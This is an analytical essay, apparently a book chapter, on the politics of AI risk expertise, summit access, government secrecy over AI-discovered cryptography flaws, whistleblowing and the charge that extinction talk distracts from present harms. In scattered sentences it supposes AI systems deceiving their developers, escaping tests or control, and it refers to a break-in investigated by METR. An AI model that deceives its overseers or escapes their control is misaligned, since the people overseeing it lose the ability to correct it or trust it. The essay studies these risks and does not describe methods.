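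Choosing perplexity as the basis for regulating models would settle several political questions without debate. Controls would depend on a model's ability, regardless of who owned it or how they used it, whereas a government worried mainly about jobs or police surveillance might prefer to limit particular uses. Somebody would also have to choose the test passages. A model may predict English news far better than Swahili court records, so this choice would partly decide whose language is used to represent human ability.

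A numerical limit would obscure other choices too. No level of perplexity corresponds to a known level of danger, so where to set the limit depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Somebody would also have to decide which safeguards were adequate and what would happen to a company that ignored the agreement. A series of limits, each of which a company may pass once it has shown enough safeguards, assumes that AI will keep getting stronger unless somebody has a reason to stop it. This excludes the view of people who would start from the opposite assumption, that AI should not get stronger unless somebody has a reason to allow it.

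The exchange was public, however, and Kaplan answered OpenAI's proposal within a week with figures that others could discuss. That is closer to politicisation than the handling of cyber defence in Estonia was, even though both speakers came from the same small industry.

### Who counts as an expert

The largest recent attempt to collect expert judgement on AI risks is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory, policy institute or government agency, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or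 governance.

They rated 24 risks. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, within five years if organisations took no further measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development.

Invitations went to people on a list that the researchers had compiled, to colleagues whom participants recommended and to contacts in professional networks. Others nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163, and a person who studies one danger may think it especially serious. The study gives this breakdown by region:

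| Region | Share of those listed | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 43% | 91 |
| Europe | 36% | 76 |
| Asia | 8% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7% | 15 |
| Middle East | 3% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2 |
| Other | under 1% | 1 |

These figures add up to 211, so the regions of the other 61 participants are unknown. Even if all 61 had come from Africa, Asia and Latin America, Europeans and North Americans would still have made up more than 60% of the panel. Nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company, fewer than one might expect from complaints that the industry dominates the subject.

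The experts judged that AI users and the people whom AI decisions affect were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant thought that affected people lacked the power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would put the blame in the wrong place. It is fair not to blame the public, but nobody was on the panel as a user or an affected person, and nobody asked these groups which risks mattered most.

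*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey with different results. The survey team emailed a random selection of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 responses were usable. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team assigned each answer to up to three categories.

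Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have made the public debate more extreme than researchers' opinions.

The wording matters here because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, may still worry most about fake news, which is already happening. The categories also split up related fears. "Alignment and control" had 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%, so the share worried about losing control of AI was larger than 3%, although still small. Respondents answered in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

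The survey also tests the claim that only specialists can judge the dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared part of it with a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers and the public cited the same three negative effects most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits, with 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers expecting AI to have no positive effect on people's lives. Technical training did not seem to change people's priorities much, at least on familiar harms.

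Academic journals also select experts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk, and read 81 of them closely. Most authors were computer scientists and engineers, and some were philosophers. Almost none of the articles discussed who owns the computers, where the chips come from, or how politics and money affect the direction of AI. Most treated AI as something that grows more capable by itself.

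Bareis and colleagues also noticed that the articles often make numerical predictions. By their account, one article speculates that a certain kind of AI system could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. They argue that such figures look objective and turn "authors" into "experts". Expert status can lead to an official role, as with Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement and later chaired a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

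The missing social analysis is a weakness in this literature, because a forecast of runaway AI holds only if somebody keeps paying for chips and electricity. But the search terms partly explain the review's finding. Bareis and colleagues looked for articles that use terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. An article about whether engineers can reliably switch off an AI system may not need to discuss ownership. The authors' narrow background also doesn't show that they are wrong. Bareis and colleagues call most of the futures in these articles "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones, a judgement they reached before the events of July 2026.

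### Who sets the acceptable risk

Even if every specialist agreed that a new model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, that would not settle whether to release it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this problem to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. In this tradition, risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act.

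Starr showed that even counting harm involves values. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people each disabled for one day. A society that cares mainly about totals will treat these cases as equal, while one that cares about individuals will think the first is worse. Starr thought that autocracies and armies tend to count totals and that democracies use both methods. Starr wrote that in a democracy the technologist's role ends once the risk has been quantified, and saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts also make the decision.

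Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have crossed this line. No legislature has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, so these groups apply their own standards. Khlaaf and Myers West think the groups use the race with China and the danger of extinction to excuse armed forces' hasty adoption of AI. They also accuse the groups of weakening engineering terms such as "safety case", which traditionally means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

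This criticism fits some speakers better than others. People who want the United States to win a race may well accept less testing, but the signatories of the pause letter asked for more caution than any government had required. Fear of extinction therefore does not always lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West also make the nuclear past sound more democratic than it was. They say elected representatives and regulators played a large part in setting safety limits, but the wartime programme in which Starr worked was secret, and voters had no say in it.

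Starr also went beyond measuring risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in daily life. A recommendation leaves the decision to others, but officials without their own number will probably start from the expert's.

The Delphi study raises the same difficulty. Its scale counts more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial figure at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks already do more damage than that every year. They accept that the different kinds of harm on each level may not be equally bad. Anyone who quotes the resulting percentages is still treating these losses of lives, money and political freedom as equivalent, probably without noticing. Saeri and colleagues also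 say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines for dams. The comparison is useful, but a dam and a general-purpose technology bring different benefits, and people might reasonably accept different risks for them.

Saeri and colleagues themselves say that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values. More data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers build, because the answer depends on how people think about blame.

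### Speaking with too much certainty

Many of the people who explain AI to the public are commentators rather than researchers reporting results. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They counted 13 by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics of both. The other three gave several views.

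Enthusiasts and catastrophists disagreed about whether the future would be wonderful or terrible, but both tended to describe a single future that was arriving fast. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated that everyone would die if work on AI continued. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think this certainty harms democracy, because if only one future is possible and time is short, citizens can do little except react, and technology companies appear best placed to lead the response. Even the critics in the sample said it was time to act, though against exploitation by AI companies.

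Some of the article's technical evidence is out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cited GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic as a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress, but newer models have overcome such problems. Commentators who expected fast progress were closer to the truth than the article suggests. The political argument does not depend on those forecasts being wrong, because even a correct forecast that powerful AI will arrive within three years does not settle who should own it or whether anyone should slow it down.

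The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offers an explanation for misplaced certainty. People who work directly on a technology know its problems, while those one step away hear about the results and are more confident. O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports this idea, but it does so only weakly. It found that researchers worry about many different things, and each researcher could still be very sure of one opinion.

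### Why expertise is more than a claim to power

The title "expert" can reflect real knowledge, even when some people use it to silence others. If AI agents can escape from a test, an engineer who says so is right, even if the warning brings the engineer a grant or a seat on a committee. An analyst who looked only at what speakers gain would dismiss that warning and the sceptics too, since sceptics also have careers and audiences.

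Hansen and Nissenbaum want scholars of international relations to learn the main technical methods, and computer scientists to recognise the political choices in their designs.

Deference to an expert should depend on what the expert is claiming and whether anyone else can check it. METR's account of the break-in deserves a lot of trust if other investigators can examine the same records, but company secrecy often prevents this. An average of 272 people's guesses about the next five years deserves less trust. These may be the best guesses available, but nobody can yet compare them with what happens, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

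Technical knowledge is necessary for deciding what to do about a danger, but it does not settle the decision. A surgeon can tell a patient the odds of an operation, and the patient decides whether to have it. Decisions about AI belong to a very large number of people, who stand to gain and lose different things. A second Delphi panel, made up of the users and workers whom the first panel rated most vulnerable, could not estimate the chance that a model will deceive its developers, but its members could say how much of that risk they would accept in return for better medicine or cheaper services, which none of the 272 experts could answer for them.

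## Invitations, secrecy and the cost of speaking

People who know something useful about AI are heard only if someone invites or quotes them, they have access to the facts, and they can bear the consequences of speaking. Security talk can make each of these conditions harder to meet, but so can money, habit and the size of a room. To tell whether security talk made the difference, it helps to ask whether organisers, officials and companies would have excluded the same people if nobody had called AI a danger to a nation or to humanity.

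### The guest list at Bletchley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, said only about 100 people would attend, because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he expected a rough split between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society.

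The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) officially lists as attendees 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 governments besides the British one, and seven international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 groups sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) gives their main complaint, that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most. UNI Global Union quotes the letter as calling the summit a "closed-door event" and "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The groups also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems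 were helping to shape the rules for those systems.

The complaint about access is partly right. Academic and civil society bodies were the largest group on the list, and they included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on harms AI already causes. The Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute were also on it, although according to About Manchester both signed the letter. But the list included no trade union, while union confederations with tens of millions of members signed the letter. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped to organise the letter, complained in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table", and said AI was already affecting how employers hired and fired them.

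The UK government saw the Bletchley summit differently. It had published a summary of its talks with outside groups before the summit, and a minister later told Parliament that the 28 governments that signed the summit's declaration represented most of the world's population. This is true in the sense that governments represent their people at any diplomatic meeting. Kenya's government represented Kenyan data labellers in this sense, but it may not have brought up their pay or working conditions.

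Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the focus on "frontier" AI (the most capable systems) by saying that nobody had yet held in-depth international discussions on that subject alone. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh, who works for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, replied that well-funded organisations already specialised in it. He accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones, but thought they should also counterbalance people who already had money and attention.

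The subject probably influenced who was invited. Ministers discussing whether a future model could help someone make a virus need the head of an AI laboratory more than they need a union official. But a meeting of 100 people would have excluded most groups whatever the subject, and heads of government often meet without unions.

### Larger crowds in Paris and New Delhi

Later summits allow a rough comparison, because their hosts emphasised danger less. France dropped "safety" from the name and held an AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The American think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The organisers said in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they had involved more than 700 people and organisations in working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society groups.

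India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was open to anyone who registered. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports the organisers' figure of about 600,000 visitors, while Deccan Herald's *Big tech giants in attendance, India sets course for AI* gives a figure of more than 500,000.

| Summit | People attending | Countries represented |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 planned | 28, including the host |
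| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | More than 100 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 500,000 to 600,000 | About 100 |

Attendance at the summits grew as the emphasis on danger faded, as one would expect if security talk keeps people out. But the hosts also had different aims. France and India both wanted investment, and a large event attracts investors. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, and companies announced or outlined more than $200 billion at the Indian summit. Three summits are too few to separate the effect of security talk from the effect of seeking investment.

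A bigger crowd also doesn't mean that more people influence the result. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (NBC News, 2026) reports that, according to attendees, the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. One union official in a room of 100 might have had more effect than 10,000 union members walking past company stands in New Delhi. CSIS notes that the size of the Paris summit made agreement much harder. That is a fair argument for smaller meetings, but it doesn't justify inviting 40 industry bodies and no union to one.

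### What a consultation lets people say

Governments also invite written comments and hold hearings, which are easier to join than a summit. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) draw on their own experience of contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada. They found that consultations give researchers a chance to influence policy, but that certain messages come to dominate, including hype and the idea that AI is inevitable. Experts who take part can end up supporting a process whose direction they doubt.

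The British government's 2023 consultation on "a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" shows how this can happen before anyone has answered a question. A respondent could propose better ways to encourage innovation safely, but someone who thought a police force should not buy face recognition at all had to dispute the premise in the title. People who rejected the general approach had less reason to reply, so officials can then report that most respondents supported it.

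Powell and McKelvey rely on two countries and their own involvement, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The pressures they describe are also mainly economic. Governments that hope to build an AI industry will ask how to build it, and did so before anyone described AI as a threat to survival. Security talk could narrow consultations further by giving officials a reason to skip them, as the Commerce Department did when it sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

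### Whom reporters quote

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published a study of how six British news outlets covered AI in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

These figures are too old to describe coverage today, but they predate ChatGPT and the pause letter by more than four years, so warnings about extinction cannot explain why British reporters relied so heavily on companies. A more likely explanation is that companies make announcements, employ press officers and respond to reporters.

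Security talk may have changed the mix of sources since then. Marsh thinks catastrophic risks appeal to journalists, and that most reporting on Bletchley repeated the summit's emphasis on them. He gives no count, and this emphasis could broaden or narrow the range of sources. An editor who wants a story about extinction may ring Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and is not a company spokesman. But the same story leaves less room for a benefits claimant wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm.

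### The cryptography case of December 2026

Secrecy also narrows the debate, because people who are free to speak lack the facts they need. This happened in December 2026 with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secure.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

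Officials had already given the public two different assessments. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

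The two companies may also have come under pressure to stop the work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked them to halt it and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies do not mention any such request in their statement. The claim that officials tried to stop the research therefore rests on anonymous sources, and the NSA disputes it.

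There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret. A software company can usually fix a faulty program with an update, but if the mathematics is weak, the algorithm has to be replaced wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to the new standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks will probably take longer. Anyone who learned the methods in the meantime could attack them and read messages intercepted earlier. Attackers who learned only the name of the algorithm would still know where to look. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

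The public also doesn't need many details, since the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. But some people are worse off without the details. Bitcoin relies on a type of mathematics that the companies neither included nor ruled out, so its owners could only guess whether their money was at risk.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding some details when people need time to repair their systems, but not slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking for weaknesses, a foreign government might find the same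 ones and tell nobody. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on trusting her.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser to defend continued research. They did not mention that she also wants the wider cryptographic research community to take part in the coordination. By their own account, they had consulted only the government.

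That matters because outside cryptographers could check the claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains how this worked for an earlier discovery. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anyone with the code could run it against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it forged a signature. Smaller improvements to an attack are harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

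In principle, a company with a complete attack could prove that it had one, without revealing the method, by forging a signature on a message that an outsider had chosen. VandeHei reports that in December the companies had not broken encryption but thought they could with enough computing power, so this proof might not have been possible then.

Much of this secrecy would exist without any talk of national survival. Security researchers have long kept flaws quiet until somebody can fix them. Anthropic published the July results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because they did not affect any system in use. The decision to withhold therefore seems to have depended on the practical danger. A request to stop legal research, if the NSA made one, goes further and looks more like a national securitising move. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest in deciding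 who may study such flaws, since it could use an unpublished one to read foreign messages.

### A testing framework that nobody outside may read

The secrecy around the government's own rules is harder to defend. In June, Trump called for a voluntary framework for testing AI models. It was ready by August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to government records with certain exemptions, and sued on 1 September.

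The group supports rigorous testing. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group objects to officials deciding which products companies may release, and to which customers, under rules that Congress and the public cannot see. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September.

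On 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's reasons.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
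| 28 messages identifying "trusted partners" | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the framework describes how officials test a model for hacking skills, publishing it could help a developer prepare for the test or an attacker find gaps. The lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing them would show a foreign spy which organisations had early access to the most powerful models.

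The draft order is the most revealing of the three because the government identified it as the record on the framework's legal authority, yet did not claim that releasing it would harm national security. It relied instead on an exemption for internal advice, which governments have used for decades to keep embarrassing or unfinished documents private. Officials could also publish a statement of the law they were relying on without releasing the draft. Security talk therefore explains part of this secrecy, but an ordinary preference for working in private explains why the government withheld the draft order, the record that matters most to anyone who wants to challenge the framework in court.

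VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks officials acted sensibly in the encryption case. He may be right, but rival companies, customers and worried citizens may never learn of a decision, whereas a company that disagrees with it can at least argue with the officials who made it.

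### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies know many facts that outsiders don't, but they can lose a lot by sharing them. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

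A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. An engineer who thought a company was about to release an unsafe model might have no crime to report.

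California's SB 53 has closed part of this gap since January 2026. It protects employees whose job at a large developer is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk, either to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. The law gives much less protection to a programmer in another department who notices something alarming, or to a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

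Technology companies used these agreements to protect trade secrets and reputations long before AI became a security matter, so employees would face them anyway. But national security could make the penalties for speaking harsher, since employees can go to prison for revealing classified information, rather than risking money for breaking a contract. As more testing takes place in classified programmes, more of what employees know about dangerous models may be classified.

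The clearest case of security language being used as a punishment is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Allen describes the administration as retaliating because the company had set limits on how others could use its technology. In August 2026 a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The security label was itself the penalty, and the government could impose it only by claiming that Anthropic was a danger. Anthropic could afford to fight in court, but a small supplier that watched the dispute might keep its objections to itself.

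### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics outside the companies have also faced legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, as part of its court case with Elon Musk. One went to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had asked for details of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring plan, including journalists and former employees.

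Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that it was normal to ask who funded an organisation that joined the other side. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon's explanation is a reasonable one for the questions about funding, because Musk owns a rival AI company and a court might want to know if he had paid for apparently independent support. It is less convincing as a reason for asking about messages on a state bill or conversations with reporters. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his career by doing so.

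The subpoenas could discourage other people from speaking, whatever OpenAI intended. A group with three employees has to pay a lawyer, and a former employee who had planned to talk to it in confidence may reconsider. OpenAI used the ordinary tools of a commercial lawsuit and did not need to appeal to security. Calvin and Johnston made the subpoenas public and probably gained a larger audience as a result, so if OpenAI was trying to silence them, it did not succeed.

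### When speaking makes the danger worse

Everyone in these cases could at least describe what was happening to them. Lene Hansen, who later wrote about cyber security with Nissenbaum, used the term "security as silence" in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000) for insecurity that people cannot voice, or can voice only by making the threat to them worse. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's mermaid, who gives up her voice to become human.

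Hansen's main example was honour killings in Pakistan. A woman who feared that her relatives would kill her might provoke them by asking for help, and one who reported a rape could face prosecution for adultery. Such women had strong reasons to keep quiet, so a search for securitising moves would miss them.

Hansen's idea of "security as silence" fits most employees of AI companies poorly. They can lose money or a career by speaking, but they don't usually increase the danger they want to warn about. They also have lawyers, journalists who want to hear from them, and sometimes another job waiting. Companies are punishing or deterring speech in these cases, which is a serious problem but a different one. A researcher who knows of an unpublished flaw in encryption is closer to Hansen's case, because a public warning could help an attacker. The case still differs from hers because the researcher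 can tell the government privately and the flaw mostly endangers other people.

Data workers fit it better in some respects. Marsh mentions Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic and sometimes traumatic material for ChatGPT. A worker who complains may lose the only income that pays for a doctor, so speaking can worsen the harm. Even so, in 2023 workers in Nairobi who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union, and others took Meta to court. Calling them silent would overlook these actions. Their bigger difficulty seems to have been getting companies and governments to respond.

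Communities under AI surveillance are the closest match. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities collected data on Uyghurs and other Muslims and used a computer system to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined an app connected to the system and reported in 2019 that contact with people abroad could count as suspicious. The system could therefore flag a Uyghur for telling a foreign journalist about the surveillance. The Chinese government justified the system as a defence against terrorism and extremism, so security talk helped to silence people and made it dangerous for them to complain about being silenced.

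A milder version can exist in a democracy. A migrant without legal papers who objects to face recognition at a railway station may have to give a name and address to the authorities who could deport them, so they might keep quiet even if the law allowed them to complain. But they might also keep quiet because they never noticed the cameras or did not mind them, and a researcher cannot tell which from the absence of complaints.

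Better evidence comes from people who have left. Uyghurs abroad have described what relatives at home could not safely say, although some reported that the authorities then pressured those relatives. Researchers can also study what happens when speaking becomes safer. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared within weeks of OpenAI releasing former staff from their agreements. The timing suggests that the agreements had kept some people quiet, though Kokotajlo and others had already begun to speak and public attention was unusually high that month.

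## Charges used to discredit speakers on AI risk

People who are free to speak may still not be taken seriously. In securitisation theory, a warning is more likely to succeed if the audience grants the speaker authority. An opponent can therefore defeat a warning without discussing the danger, by persuading the audience that the speaker is not worth listening to. Critics accuse people who warn about extinction of distracting the public from present harms, serving AI companies or preaching a religion. Those who give the warnings often call their critics complacent or ignorant.

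### Answering the claim or attacking the speaker

A speaker's interests matter less the more easily listeners can check the evidence themselves. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse and offers to replace it. The homeowner has good reason to get a second opinion, because the builder stands to gain, but that motive doesn't show that the roof is sound. If the builder points to a crack that anyone can see, the motive hardly matters.

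*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in 2024 a committee of the British House of Lords thought fears of extinction exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. But the committee did not rule out a catastrophe, because dangerous capabilities might spread fast and there were no early-warning signs to watch for. Someone who disagrees with this judgement can bring evidence against it, whereas an opponent who dismisses a speaker as a fanatic or a company stooge gives the speaker no such judgement to answer.

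### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

People who agree on little else have made the distraction charge. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of big technology companies, has called talk of extinction a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said in 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". The journal *Nature* published an editorial that June headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

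Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from the critics' articles and interviews.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians to write laws about future systems.
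2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each supposed effect of talk about extinction exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Among politicians, Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

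Swoboda and colleagues accept that some measures compete. A regulator who worries mainly about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which may do little to stop a system from escaping control. The researchers are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check their reasoning. The weak point in their argument is the evidence about politicians. Newsom's record shows that a governor can deal with deepfakes while a bill on catastrophe is under discussion, but not what the legislature would have done with the time it spent on SB 1047.

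A simpler version of the charge is about attention and does not depend on claims about executives or investment. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If everyone is discussing extinction, fewer people will discuss wrongful arrests based on face recognition.

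The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms holds only if such talk takes attention from those harms, rather than from sport or celebrity news, and if the danger of extinction is small. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, moving some attention away from biased hiring software could be the right decision. Critics who use the charge to avoid discussing the size of the danger are therefore assuming that it is small.

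### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

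The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control, read none. The headlines came from real articles that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

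Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three questions. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses makes it more likely that some will appear true by chance.

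| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
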